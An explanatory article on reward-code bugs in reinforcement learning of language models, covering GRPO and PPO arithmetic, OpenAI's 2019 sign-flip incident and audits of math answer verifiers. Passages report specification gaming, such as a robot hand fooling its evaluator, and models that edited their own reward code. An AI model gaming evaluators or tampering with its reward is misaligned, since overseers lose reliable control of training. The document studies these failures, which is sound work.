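# Bugs in reward code: failures of the objective, of the reward channel, or a separate kind

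## How a training run turns an intention into a reward number

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on a score, called the reward, which a computer program calculates for each output. When that program contains a mistake and training goes wrong, the failure could be in the objective the designers chose, in the delivery of the score to the model, or in something separate from both.

Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes two prominent forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, which is a program, or sometimes another model, that checks an answer and returns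 a number, usually 0 or 1. Developers use RLVR mostly for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong.

### Policy, reward and update

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. The model answers a question by drawing one fragment of text after another from those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a probability. Each output gets a reward, which is a single number. The policy update then changes the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable.

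Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the arithmetic of a widely used method called GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times, the verifier scores each answer, and each answer i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here r_i is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the policy gives eight answers, and two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two rewarded answers then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58, so the update raises the probability of the two and lowers that of the six. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

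The formula doesn't refer to arithmetic or truth, so if the two 1s went to wrong answers, the update would push just as hard towards those. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### One arithmetic answer, stage by stage

In a school problem, a box holds 12 eggs, 5 of them break, and the model must work out how many are whole. The model writes, "There are 12 eggs and 5 break, so 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7."

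The intended reward is the score the designers want this output to get, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here they surely want a high score. They can go wrong even at this stage by wanting the wrong thing. They might care only about the answer, 7, when the children who will use the model need working they can follow. Gupta and Joshi point out that targeting final-answer correctness is itself a choice. Under a stricter target, a right answer reached through flawed steps deserves no reward.

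The stated reward is the rule the designers set down in a formula, a design note or instructions to raters. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced RLVR under that name, sets the reward to α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, where α is 10. A stated rule can leave out part of the intention. If the designers wanted sound working but wrote only this formula, a response that says "12 − 6 = 7" earns the full 10 when the correct answer is 7.

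The implemented reward is the function that the reward code computes. A programmer has to turn the words "if correct" into operations on text that a computer can execute. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the code behind *Tulu 3* extracts the final number in the output and compares it with the stored answer. This works for the egg problem. If the code took the first number instead, it would read 12 in the correct output and give it 0, while an output that opens with "7, perhaps?" and settles on 8, which is wrong, would get 10. Ray (2026) planted this mistake, among others, in test verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. In the audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), widely used checkers differed by 41 points in how well they judged answers.

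The delivered reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm in a given episode, which consists of one question, one output and one score. That number may pass through several steps after the checker computes it. The Tulu 3 team ran answer generation and weight updates at the same time on separate processors, and the learner always trained on the second-latest batch of answers. Suppose that in a similar system one program returned scores in the order the checks finished, while another read them in the order the questions were sent. The egg answer, which the checker scored 10, could then reach the learner with the 0 that belonged to its neighbour.

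The last stage is the update. The Tulu 3 team's learning algorithm, PPO, compares the probability the policy gave an output when producing it with the probability it gives the same output during learning. It clips the ratio of the two if that ratio is too far from 1. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network, can make the two probabilities differ. If a programmer leaves it on, the algorithm may clip every ratio, and then the weights do not change. In that case the egg answer earned a reward of 10 and the algorithm received it, but the model learned nothing from it. The bug is in the training code, and the reward was right at every stage.

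### The same route with human raters

Cheerful writing and good summaries have no answer key to score against. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built the score from people's choices instead. Labelers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the best one. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each continuation a score r. The predicted chance that a labeler picks a continuation is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Trained on as few as 5,000 human comparisons, the reward model could replace the labelers over about two million training episodes.

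The stages are the same as for the eggs. In the task about mood, the designers intended a high score for happy text that a reader would find acceptable. For the stated reward, they instructed labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation and to treat sexually explicit or offensive material as strongly negative. They also supplied about 50 comparisons of their own, and acknowledged that the instructions did not completely define the task. The implemented reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model departs from the original language model:

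R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula, x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, π is the policy being trained, ρ is the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Labelers judged style, and the team relied on the penalty for another part of the task, keeping the text coherent and on topic.

Mistakes can enter here as well. For summaries, the team told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the trained model copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time. During the same project, a code rewrite flipped the sign of the reward. Unlike the egg checker, a reward model is a learned approximation of human judgement, so it can score outputs wrongly even when every line of code is right. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object.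 It learned to hover between the object and the camera instead, which fooled the human evaluator.

### Objective, reward channel and learned goal

Accounts of how training goes wrong place the failure in the objective, the reward channel or the learned goal. Any of these three can fail even when the code has no mistakes.

In an objective failure, training goes wrong because the algorithm optimizes the wrong reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and collected the reward without any stacking. They call this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

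In a channel failure, the reward is sound but something alters it on its way to the learner. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which the agent receives, and study how an agent might interfere with the machinery in between. Their real-world example is a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that drove the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. Anthropic, an AI company, has studied a milder version in language models, which it trained in settings where small tricks were rewarded, such as telling users what they want to hear. The code of the models' reward function had been written correctly, but they occasionally went on to change it, according to *An Approach to Technical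 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

The learned goal is what the trained model pursues, which may differ from the reward that trained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report a starker case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. In training, the agent earned reward only for the right order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that such failures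 can occur even when the designers have specified the reward function perfectly.

### What counts as a reward bug

A reward bug is a mistake in code or configuration that makes the implemented or delivered reward differ from the stated reward.

Reward code can implement a rule correctly even when the rule is a bad one. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. A programmer could read that reward code line by line and find nothing to fix, because the fault was in the rule.

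A deliberate approximation leaves a gap between the intention and the reward code, but it isn't a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that stopped at the end of a sentence. Their code looked for a period between the 16th and 24th tokens (fragments of text) and gave a fixed reward of −1 if it found none. The period in "Dr." could presumably satisfy this rule. They called it "a crude approximation" and judged it good enough for the purpose.

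The mistake can also be in the published formula. The same paper gives the reward model's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, without a minus sign. Minimizing that formula would teach the reward model to score the labelers' favourites lowest. Yet people preferred the resulting policy's text to the original model's 86% of the time, so the code evidently had the correct sign and only the printed formula was wrong.

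The definition is weakest where the stated reward is vague, which is often. *Tulu 3* states its rule as "if correct" in the formula, but as an exact match against the extracted answer in its summary of the mathematics data. Suppose the stored answer is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". Code that gives no reward departs from the first wording but follows the second. Whether the code contains a reward bug depends on which wording one takes as the rule.

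### Why the place of bugs is in dispute

"The objective" is just as ambiguous, since it may mean the intention, the stated rule or the running code. The Lego reward's stated rule failed to capture the intention, whereas the checker that reads the first number instead of the last has code that departs from its stated rule.

If "objective" means the designers' intention, both objectives were sound, because the designers wanted a stacked block and correct sums, and the errors came in later. Hardly anything counts as an objective failure in this sense. If it means the stated rule, only the Lego case is an objective failure, because the Lego rule was wrong, while "reward correct answers" was right and the code failed to carry it out. If it means the running code, both cases are objective failures, because each training run optimized a wrong function exactly as the computer evaluated it. Ray uses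 this last sense when he concludes that "the reward implementation becomes the optimization target".

The channel's boundary is also loosely defined. Everitt and colleagues include the implemented reward function, the mechanism that feeds it data, and any means the user has of updating it in what they call the reward process. If the channel is that whole process, it includes the faulty checker, but if it starts at the checker's output, it includes only the mis-sorted scores.

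The learned goal is easier to rule out. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for models that received correct feedback in training, which excludes a model trained on a buggy reward. The Google DeepMind paper names only two sources of misalignment, goal misgeneralization and a flaw in the specification used to design the system. Under that division, a reward bug has to count as a flaw in the specification, even if the designers specified the right thing and a programmer mistyped it.

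## The 2019 sign error in OpenAI's language-model training

In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. A refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing what it does, reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues describe what followed in a paragraph of their paper headed "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior".

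### The overnight run

The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, judged the continuations and were told never to choose sexually explicit or offensive text, even if it expressed a positive attitude. After the refactor, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

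Ziegler and colleagues write that labelers were told to give explicit text "very low ratings", but the instructions they print have labelers choose the best of four continuations. An earlier version of the task used ratings from 1 to 10, so the incident may date from then, or their wording may be imprecise. The reward model would learn to score explicit text low either way.

A sign error like this usually turns the output into nonsense. OpenAI's researchers described the result in this case as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The difference comes from the KL penalty, the second term of the reward.

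### The best policy for the correct reward

The training reward was R = r − β log(π/ρ), the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The logarithm is positive if the trained model π makes a continuation y more probable than the original model ρ did, and negative if less probable. Its average over the trained model's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much they differ, in units called nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the models are identical.

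The policy with the highest average R is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve for r, which gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z, and put it into the formula for R. The ρ terms cancel:

R = β log Z − β log( π / π* )

For a given excerpt, β log Z does not depend on the policy. The other term averages to minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, so the total is highest when π equals π*.

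Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as updating beliefs on evidence. The original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and an excerpt has only three possible continuations. The original model writes a neutral one 70% of the time, a cheerful one 29% of the time and an explicit one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, +2 and −4. The team had scaled the scores so that the original model's text averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so −4 is very low. Multiplying each starting probability by e^(r/β), and then doing the same with r negated, gives these results:

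| Continuation | ρ | r | Weight, correct sign | Final probability | Weight, r negated | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 4% | 0.70 | 2% |
| Cheerful | 0.29 | +2 | 15.83 | 96% | 0.005 | 0.02% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −4 | 0.000003 | 0.00002% | 29.81 | 98% |

With the correct sign, the cheerful text gets about 96%. If the code negates r and leaves the penalty unchanged, the explicit text goes from 1% to about 98%. The penalty still keeps the model to things the original model might have written, but the highest scores now go to the worst of them.

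The same arithmetic may explain why the model ended up producing explicit text when merely sad text would also have scored badly. A gloomy continuation with a score of −2 could start out ten times as likely as the explicit one and end up less than a fifth as likely. The original model did have to give explicit text some probability, since the formula multiplies ρ and cannot raise a probability from zero. The team had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and at least one excerpt in the paper reads like a love scene.

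### Four combinations of signs

A bug can flip the sign of r, the KL term, or both. If the KL term has the wrong sign, the model gains reward by moving away from ordinary text.

| Reward that the learner maximizes | Best policy with only the three continuations | Best policy when any string is possible |
|---|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ), as intended | Cheerful, 96% | Fluent, cheerful text |
| −r − β log(π/ρ), score flipped | Explicit, 98% | Fluent, explicit text |
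| r + β log(π/ρ), KL term flipped | Cheerful, 100% | A wildly improbable string |
| −r + β log(π/ρ), both flipped | Explicit, 100% | A wildly improbable string |

The formula for π* does not apply once the KL term has flipped. The best policy then puts all its probability on the one continuation with the highest sum of its score and −β log ρ. If r has flipped too, the score is negated in this sum. Of the three continuations, the cheerful one has the highest sum (2.6 points) if r has the correct sign, and the explicit one does (6.3 points) if r has flipped.

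The result changes for a real model, which can write any string of tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/50,257 or less, so some string of 24 tokens has a probability below e^−259. With β at 0.5, that string receives a bonus of about 130 points, and no plausible score from the reward model is large enough to offset it.

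A training run might never reach that particular string. It begins with π equal to ρ, where the logarithm is zero, and a flipped KL term then rewards whatever the model has started to write more often. The model could converge on some arbitrary phrase instead. The team's safeguard would have made this worse. For the sentiment task, they adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 10 nats, raising β by up to 2% at a time if the divergence was too high. With the KL term flipped, a higher β pushes the model further from natural text, which raises the divergence and then β again.

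Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to maximize the score of a classifier of Amazon reviews, without the KL penalty that would have kept its output close to natural language. Given a passage about a woman's love for a man, it wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and it wrote the same words after a line about an exploded aircraft. The classifier scored this policy's text around +8 on average, equivalent to a 99.97% chance that a review is positive. When the team added a bonus for varied output, the model produced equally unnatural phrases, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

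Korbak and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Flipping the penalty's sign is a worse mistake than dropping the penalty, because it rewards the policy for producing strange text.

A penalty can act almost as if its sign were flipped even when the formula in the code is correct. According to Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, some text-generation settings let a model push its estimated KL divergence below zero, although the true divergence can't be negative. The program subtracts the estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate increases the reward. Exploiting this is often easier for the model than learning the task.

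### One term flipped twice

Read literally, the explanation of the bug contradicts the reported result. Ziegler and colleagues write that a flipped reward normally leads to incoherence, but that "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If r and the KL term had each changed sign once, the model should have produced incoherent text. But they report that training was "still regularizing towards natural language", so the KL term must have ended up with the correct sign.

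The likely explanation is that it changed sign twice. "The reward" that flipped would then be the total, R, which includes the penalty. This also makes sense of the remark about incoherence, because negating r alone would leave the penalty intact and the text fluent. Writing P for β log(π/ρ), the steps are:

Intended reward formula: r − P

KL term flipped: r + P

Total flipped as well: −(r + P) = −r − P

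The score ends up reversed, and the penalty is back where it started.

In a video script for the channel Rational Animations, Jai and an author who goes by Writer offer a similar reconstruction. They suggest that a researcher may have deleted a single minus sign, and that the inverted code fed both the coherence term and the total. They had no inside knowledge and acknowledge that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details. The company never published the code change, so the double flip remains an inference from a few sentences.

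Deleting one character could cause this error. The program has to subtract the penalty P from the reward r, and because learning software usually minimizes a loss, programmers also negate the whole objective. A code sample in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* marks this second negation with the comment "negative because we minimize". If a programmer writes one function that negates its input, uses it for both steps, and then deletes its minus sign, the program adds P to r and minimizes r + P. This is the same as maximizing −r − P.

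Sign conventions still vary between descriptions of this kind of code. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library for training language models, non_score_reward is β times the KL divergence, and the library subtracts it from the score. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reconstruction of the code that OpenAI released in 2019, defines non_score_reward the same way but describes the program as adding it to the score. A programmer who followed that description literally would turn the penalty into a bonus.

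The slip seems to be only in the prose. In one sample output from the reconstruction, a score of 2.09 and a KL divergence of 19.45 give a total of 1.50, which fits subtraction with a β of 0.03. That output mostly repeats "We're dating now", so a KL penalty with the correct sign can still be too small to keep the text coherent.

### Where the sign went wrong

The output suggests that the labelers followed their instructions and that the reward model's scores were roughly right. The trained model reliably wrote the kind of text that labelers had instructions to reject. If the labelers had clicked at random, or if the reward model had learned nothing from them, negating the score would have pushed the model in an arbitrary direction.

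A mistake in training the reward model could have produced the same behaviour. If a programmer had coded the reward model's loss as the paper misprints it, the policy would have trained on −r and presumably written the same explicit text. But this would not have affected the KL penalty, and Ziegler and colleagues state that their bug did. This suggests that the bug was in the code between the reward model and the weight update.

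ICLR Blogposts found that the version of the program OpenAI released computes a KL term for every token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. An edit made before that addition can change the sign of only one of the two quantities, while a single minus sign applied afterward reverses both.

A minus sign on the total reward could also have reversed the fixed reward of −1 for a missing period, giving the model +1 for leaving the period out. Explicit text with a score of −4 would still have been the better choice, because it would have earned +4.

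The implemented reward had the wrong sign, although the reward stated in the formula and the instructions to labelers had the right one. Writer and Jai nevertheless call the incident "outer misalignment", a failure to specify correctly what one wants.

### How someone might have stopped the run

Ziegler and colleagues propose a remedy modeled on the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories pull when they see a problem. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training. According to *Andon*, a guide from Toyota's British branch, every worker may stop the production line over a threat to quality. A reader commented under the guide that at Toyota's Kentucky plant, a pull first alerts a team leader, and the line stops only if that person can't solve the problem. Because the training ran overnight, an alert would have gone to people who were asleep, but a labeler with a stop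 button could have ended the run without them.

The cord only helps if labelers see the model's output while it trains. In the team's offline method, labelers judged text from the original model, and the reward model stayed fixed once policy training began. In the online method, labelers also judged text from the changing model throughout the run, and the team retrained the reward model on their new choices. The proposal of a cord suggests that this run was online. If so, labelers could have seen the output quite early, since OpenAI's summary of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between a sample and its label.

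It would also mean that careful labeling made the problem worse. Each time labelers rejected explicit text, the reward model got better at recognizing it, and because the sign was flipped, training then encouraged that text more precisely. Writer and Jai describe this as a feedback loop in which the humans struggled to correct the model while the code rewarded the text they rejected.

The online system could also have exposed the bug in another way. Some of its comparisons showed labelers two continuations from the original model and two from the trained one, so that the team could track how often labelers preferred the trained model. If the system already worked this way that night, that figure should have fallen towards zero. An automatic rule that halted training when labelers consistently preferred the original model would have worked without anyone on the team being awake or any labeler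 raising an alarm. Individual labelers might well have hesitated to raise one, because they saw four continuations at a time and their instructions had prepared them for occasional offensive text.

Other measurements would have looked healthy. The total reward that the learning algorithm received would have gone up as it does in a good run. Practitioners also watch the KL divergence, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. In this run the penalty was apparently working, so the divergence could have stayed near its target of 10 nats. That target still allows a large change in behavior, since a model 10 nats from the original can always write a kind of text that the original would have produced once in about 22,000 attempts.

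Developers now rely less on the KL penalty. Lambert, in a course on these training methods, describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, no KL term at all. Without that term, if the score's sign were flipped, nothing in the reward would keep the model's output in natural language. A flipped verifier, the extreme case of verifier error, would reward only wrong answers, coherent or not.

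### A failure with no known bug

The same project had another bad result, for which nobody has reported a coding mistake. The team trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each. The news model copied whole sentences 98% of the time and the Reddit model 71% of the time. Both copied selectively. The news model started its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble.

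Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained models on 60% of the articles and 55% of the posts. OpenAI reported that the researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is an easy way to follow the labelers' instructions about accuracy. They checked 30 of the copying model's news summaries and 30 of its Reddit summaries, and judged 29 and 26 of them accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 19 and 8, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Copying was, up to a point, a reasonable response to the instructions.

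One explanation for why labelers preferred copies to good summaries written by people is that they wanted to work fast. Checking whether a summary copies the source takes much less time than checking whether it is true and covers the main points. OpenAI describes the labelers' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". Collecting labels online, while the model trained, made quality control harder, and the team failed to catch the habit in time. They planned to collect future labels in large batches, with training in between, to leave more time for checks.

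The exact result may depend on the setup, since a post in ICLR Blogposts reported that summarization training was brittle and the copying was difficult to reproduce, although the reward went up. But the original explanation does not require a bug. The labelers' choices differed from what the researchers wanted, the reward model learned those choices, and the code passed the score on with the correct sign. A programmer could fix the sign error by restoring a minus sign, but to fix the summaries, the researchers had to change what labelers did, through clearer instructions or better checks on their work.

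An Andon cord, a way for labelers to stop training, would not have helped with the summaries because the labelers approved of them. Similar labelers would have had good reason to stop the sentiment run.

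## Answer parsers and checkers that misjudge correct and incorrect answers

The sign error at OpenAI reversed every score in the run, but faults in verifiers are usually narrower. A program may score thousands of answers correctly but reject a correct one because it ends in a period. A correct answer that gets no reward is a false negative, and a wrong answer that gets one is a false positive.

A mathematics verifier compares the model's answer with a stored answer, called the reference. The reference is usually a short string, often in LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. The model may write the same value differently, so the verifier has to check whether two different strings represent the same value.

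### From a page of working to a verdict

Hugging Face's open-source library *Math-Verify* extracts an answer, converts it into a form that the algebra program SymPy can work with, and compares the result with the reference answer. To extract the answer, it searches the text with a list of patterns, ordered from the most specific answer formats to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the library tries the last match first.

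A parser that accepts too few answer formats can mark correct answers wrong. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, used to require the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When a model wrote "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", the old parser found no answer and the correct 5 was marked wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the parser and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in boxes, almost tripled. The table of repaired cases still shows the new parser reading a boxed 41 as 4, which is either a misprint or a new extraction error.

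A broad search pattern can extract an answer that the model never gave. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a test in which the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached a final answer, and a fallback pattern took a number from the middle of the reasoning instead. After the team raised the limit, switched off the long reasoning and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original model 89.5%. Similarly, Hugging Face warns that in responses to multiple-choice questions, a search for the letters A to D often finds a stray one, such as the "A" in "A triangle has three sides".

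Next, the program normalizes the answers by removing differences that should not matter, such as spaces and bracket styles. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, gives a case where it removes too little. The reference was `\frac{1}{2}` and the model wrote `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)`, the same fraction in larger type and in brackets. The scorer's rules changed `\dfrac` to `\frac` and deleted `\left` and `\right`, but apparently left the brackets, so the strings still differed. Removing too much can make a wrong answer pass. Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10. If it also reduces "10 m" to 10, it will accept "10 m" when the correct answer is "10 cm", a length a hundred times smaller.

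The verifier can then compare the two answers as text, as numbers or as algebra. A text comparison rejects 2√2 when the reference is √8. A numerical comparison needs a tolerance, or it will reject 0.333333 when the reference is 1/3. An algebraic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.

The choice of scorer can affect measured accuracy more than any difference between models. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* applies three scorers to the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 18.55% with a scorer that looked for "Answer:" near the end of the response and compared the answer with the reference as text. It was 78.15% when the scorer could also read boxed answers, and 96.35% with Math-Verify, which uses algebra to compare answers. But even Math-Verify could not read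 some responses after training made the model more concise. These responses followed the prompt by ending with a line like "Answer: north" and no box.

Checking for algebraic equivalence can also accept wrong answers. The post lists x² − 2x + 1 as a correct answer that text comparison rejects when the reference is (x − 1)². But if the question was to factor x² − 2x + 1, that answer only repeats the question. Hugging Face's library guards against a version of this problem. By default, it rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying it out.

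The checker may also fail to return a verdict, because simplifying an expression can take very long and unfamiliar notation can crash the parser. One widely copied design crashed or timed out on every unreduced fraction (such as 12/36 for 1/3) in a test of 2,062. The learning algorithm still needs a number, so if the code records the crash as 0, a correct answer is scored as wrong. A missing time limit, one of the bug classes Ray planted in his test verifiers, can let a submitted program with an endless loop hang the checker.

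### Proving an error by rewriting a known answer

Measuring such errors normally requires a human or a stronger model to decide which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit by the independent researcher Esther Xin, avoids this by altering the reference answer in ways whose effect on correctness is already known. For example, rewriting `\frac{1}{2}` as `\dfrac{1}{2}` changes its size on the page but not its value, so a verifier that rejects the rewritten answer has produced a false negative. Adding 1 to the reference makes it incorrect, so a verifier that accepts the result has produced a false positive.

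Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They usually rewrite a model's input to test the model, but Xin rewrote answers to test the grader. The proof holds only if the rewrite doesn't change whether the answer is correct, and keeping the value equal doesn't guarantee that. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3 but is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms.

Xin audited four verifiers by applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites preserved the meaning, some changed it, and others, such as putting the answer in a box, tested formats that a verifier may or may not support. About 3,000 of the answers came from existing collections of problems. Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals were only 0.1% of the existing ones. Two of the verifiers were configurations of Math-Verify, one extracting LaTeX and the other only plain expressions such as 1/2.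 The third was a string normalizer from DeepSeek's mathematics project, and the fourth compared answers as text, then as numbers, then with SymPy. Each check ran in a separate process with a five-second limit, and the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

She recorded crashes and timeouts separately from refusals, because a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise get a perfect false-positive rate. The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites that counted towards its score and accepted all of those, so its only failures there were crashes or timeouts. The two Math-Verify configurations always returned a verdict, so their failures were all refusals.

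### The contract matrix

Rejecting a set is arguably not a defect in a verifier that was never meant to read sets. Xin therefore drew up a "contract matrix", a table of the kinds of rewrite within each verifier's claimed scope, and counted a rejection as a defect only if the verifier's contract covered that kind of rewrite. DeepSeek's normalizer rejected all 634 rewrites of sets and intervals, but none of these rejections counted as defects because they fell outside its contract. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected 37.5% of the same rewrites, and all of these rejections counted because its contract covers sets.

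| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites in its contract | Accepted | Accepted, without the made-up answers | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek string normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 50.3% |
| Three-level cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% | 74.1% |

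Xin describes the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs, but the contracts exclude different rewrites for different verifiers. Adding the excluded rewrites back, using her supplementary figures, lowers DeepSeek's normalizer from 95.2% to about 87%, level with the cascade, so there is no longer a clear winner. The plain-expression configuration drops to about 42%, which makes the spread slightly wider.

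Without the made-up answers, the top two verifiers change places and the spread narrows from 41 points to 31, although she also writes that the order holds. The plain-expression configuration comes last by a wide margin either way.

Xin acknowledges that the contract assignments are judgement calls, and she published the matrix so that others could contest them. For example, the plain-expression configuration rejected `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a period. The matrix counts this as a defect because it treats the failure as one of punctuation, which the contract covers. But the same configuration is exempt from handling `\dfrac{1}{2}`, so one could argue that LaTeX fractions are outside its contract altogether, with or without a period. The case for a defect is easier to support for the LaTeX configuration, because Hugging Face's documentation lists "spaces, dots" among the small formatting differences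 that the library fixes.

By default, Math-Verify repairs some malformed LaTeX, so that "frac13" becomes 1/3. In the documentation, Hugging Face advises turning such repairs off for rewards, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX. Rejecting a correct answer because its LaTeX is malformed could therefore be a defect in a leaderboard but correct behaviour in a training run.

What counts as a false positive also depends on the contract. Ray gave Math-Verify ten responses in which the right number appeared in the prose but not as a marked final answer, and the library accepted all ten. He calls this an "accepted-language mismatch" with his own stricter contract. A stricter checker rejected all ten but could parse only 76 of his 100 test responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

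### Periods, line breaks and disagreement

Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify. A period or a line break after the answer was often enough to change the verdict. Xin concludes that the real problem is much simpler than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which an earlier guide from Hugging Face gave as the reason one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

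Part of that share comes from the test's design, since half of the rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation. Her conclusion still holds for the LaTeX configuration, which rejected 37% of these rewrites and only about 3% of the others. It is weaker for the plain-expression configuration, where whitespace and punctuation changes made up 68% of the counted rewrites and 74% of the failures, and the verifier also rejected about 38% of the other rewrites.

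The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so a developer who changes one setting could change the reward for a large share of correct answers without editing the library. However, more than a third of the roughly 15,600 disagreements involve two kinds of rewritten fraction that are outside the plain-expression configuration's stated scope. DeepSeek's normalizer and the cascade are different programs, but they disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged.

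Differences in supported formats are just as large. The LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, while DeepSeek's normalizer accepted none because it needs another program to extract the answer from the box first. Xin does not count this as a defect, but if a team connected the normalizer directly to a model trained to box its answers, it would reject all of them.

### Accepting 10,001 for 10,000

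The audit also found a false positive with an exact threshold. The cascade accepts two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 1 part in 10,000:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The permitted difference is 0.01% of the reference. For a reference of 500, that is 0.05, so the cascade rejects 501. For 9,999, it is 0.9999, so the cascade still rejects 10,000. At a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference reaches 1 and 10,001 passes. At a million, any answer within 100 passes.

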